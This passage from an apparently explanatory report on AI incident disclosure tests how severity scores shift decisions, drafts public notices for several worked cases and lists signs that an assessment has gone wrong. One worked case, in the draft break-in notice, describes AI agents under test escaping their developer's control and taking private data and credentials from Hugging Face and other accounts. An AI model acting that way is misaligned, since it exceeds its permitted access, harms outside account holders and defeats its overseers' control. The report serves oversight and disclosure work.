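Only the Turkish decision changes, and lowering just the score for irremediable character would be enough to change it. The other two columns of the earlier comparison stay the same because they do not use severity scores. But the concern test is just as sensitive to small changes in the Turkish case, because the mean would fall to 3.25 if one of the four groups lowered its rating by a point.

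The other three decisions look stable because they don't depend on the scores. OpenAI would disclose the break-in because of the list, and the level of distress because the harm is continuing. It would leave the insulin flaw undisclosed because the app was not in use. Without the list, OpenAI would not have to disclose the break-in at a score of 3, but it would at a score of 4.

A developer should therefore vary the facts as well as the scores. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria this way. They changed details such as the number of countries affected or the data available from developers to see when the classification would change. For the insulin app, a developer could add the pilot study. For the break-in, it could suppose that the agents had never left OpenAI's own network, in which case the decision would depend on whether the list covers a developer's own systems.

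### What the notices would say

OpenAI would send its notice about the break-in directly to Hugging Face, Modal and the owners of the accounts, and publish it for everyone else:

> Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents we were testing escaped our control and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face and accounts on other services, where they obtained private data and login credentials. If you have a Hugging Face account, replace your access tokens and check for activity you don't recognise.

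It would address the notice about distress to the public, and also send it to health authorities and crisis lines:

> In a typical week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, although these estimates include some false alarms. We do not yet know how often ChatGPT made their condition worse. We will issue another notice if either share rises by a fifth.

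If its own records confirmed the fall in traffic, Google would write to the affected outlets and publish the same text in Turkish for their readers:

> Changes to our search and news services have sharply reduced the number of readers we send to several independent news sites in Turkey, and one site that has closed named the changes as a cause. Any affected publisher can ask us for its traffic records and a review of how the changes affected it.

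The third notice describes an effect but no intent to harm, so Google could publish it while still denying bias.

### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

A board member, auditor or regulator reviewing an assessment could look for these signs:

- The people worst affected are missing from the list of those consulted, and the developer doesn't explain why.
- The developer averaged the three severity scores. The formula in Coolset's *How we calculate impacts, risks & opportunities scores*, a guide to a sustainability reporting tool, does this. It would reduce the Turkish case from 4 to 3.3.
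- A grave harm dropped down the ranking because the developer multiplied it by a low likelihood, or estimated the likelihood only after fixing the fault.
- The threshold, or the written description of a score, changed after the incident. GRI tells companies to record any change in their approach, the reasons for it and its implications, so a reviewer can compare the dates.
- The number of victims is the same as in the first notice, although the investigation continued for weeks.
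- Staff who saw early signs of the problem never spoke to the people who scored it.
- The reported level of a continuing harm fell in the same period in which the developer changed how it measures that harm.
- Several incidents with the same cause appear separately, each just below the threshold.
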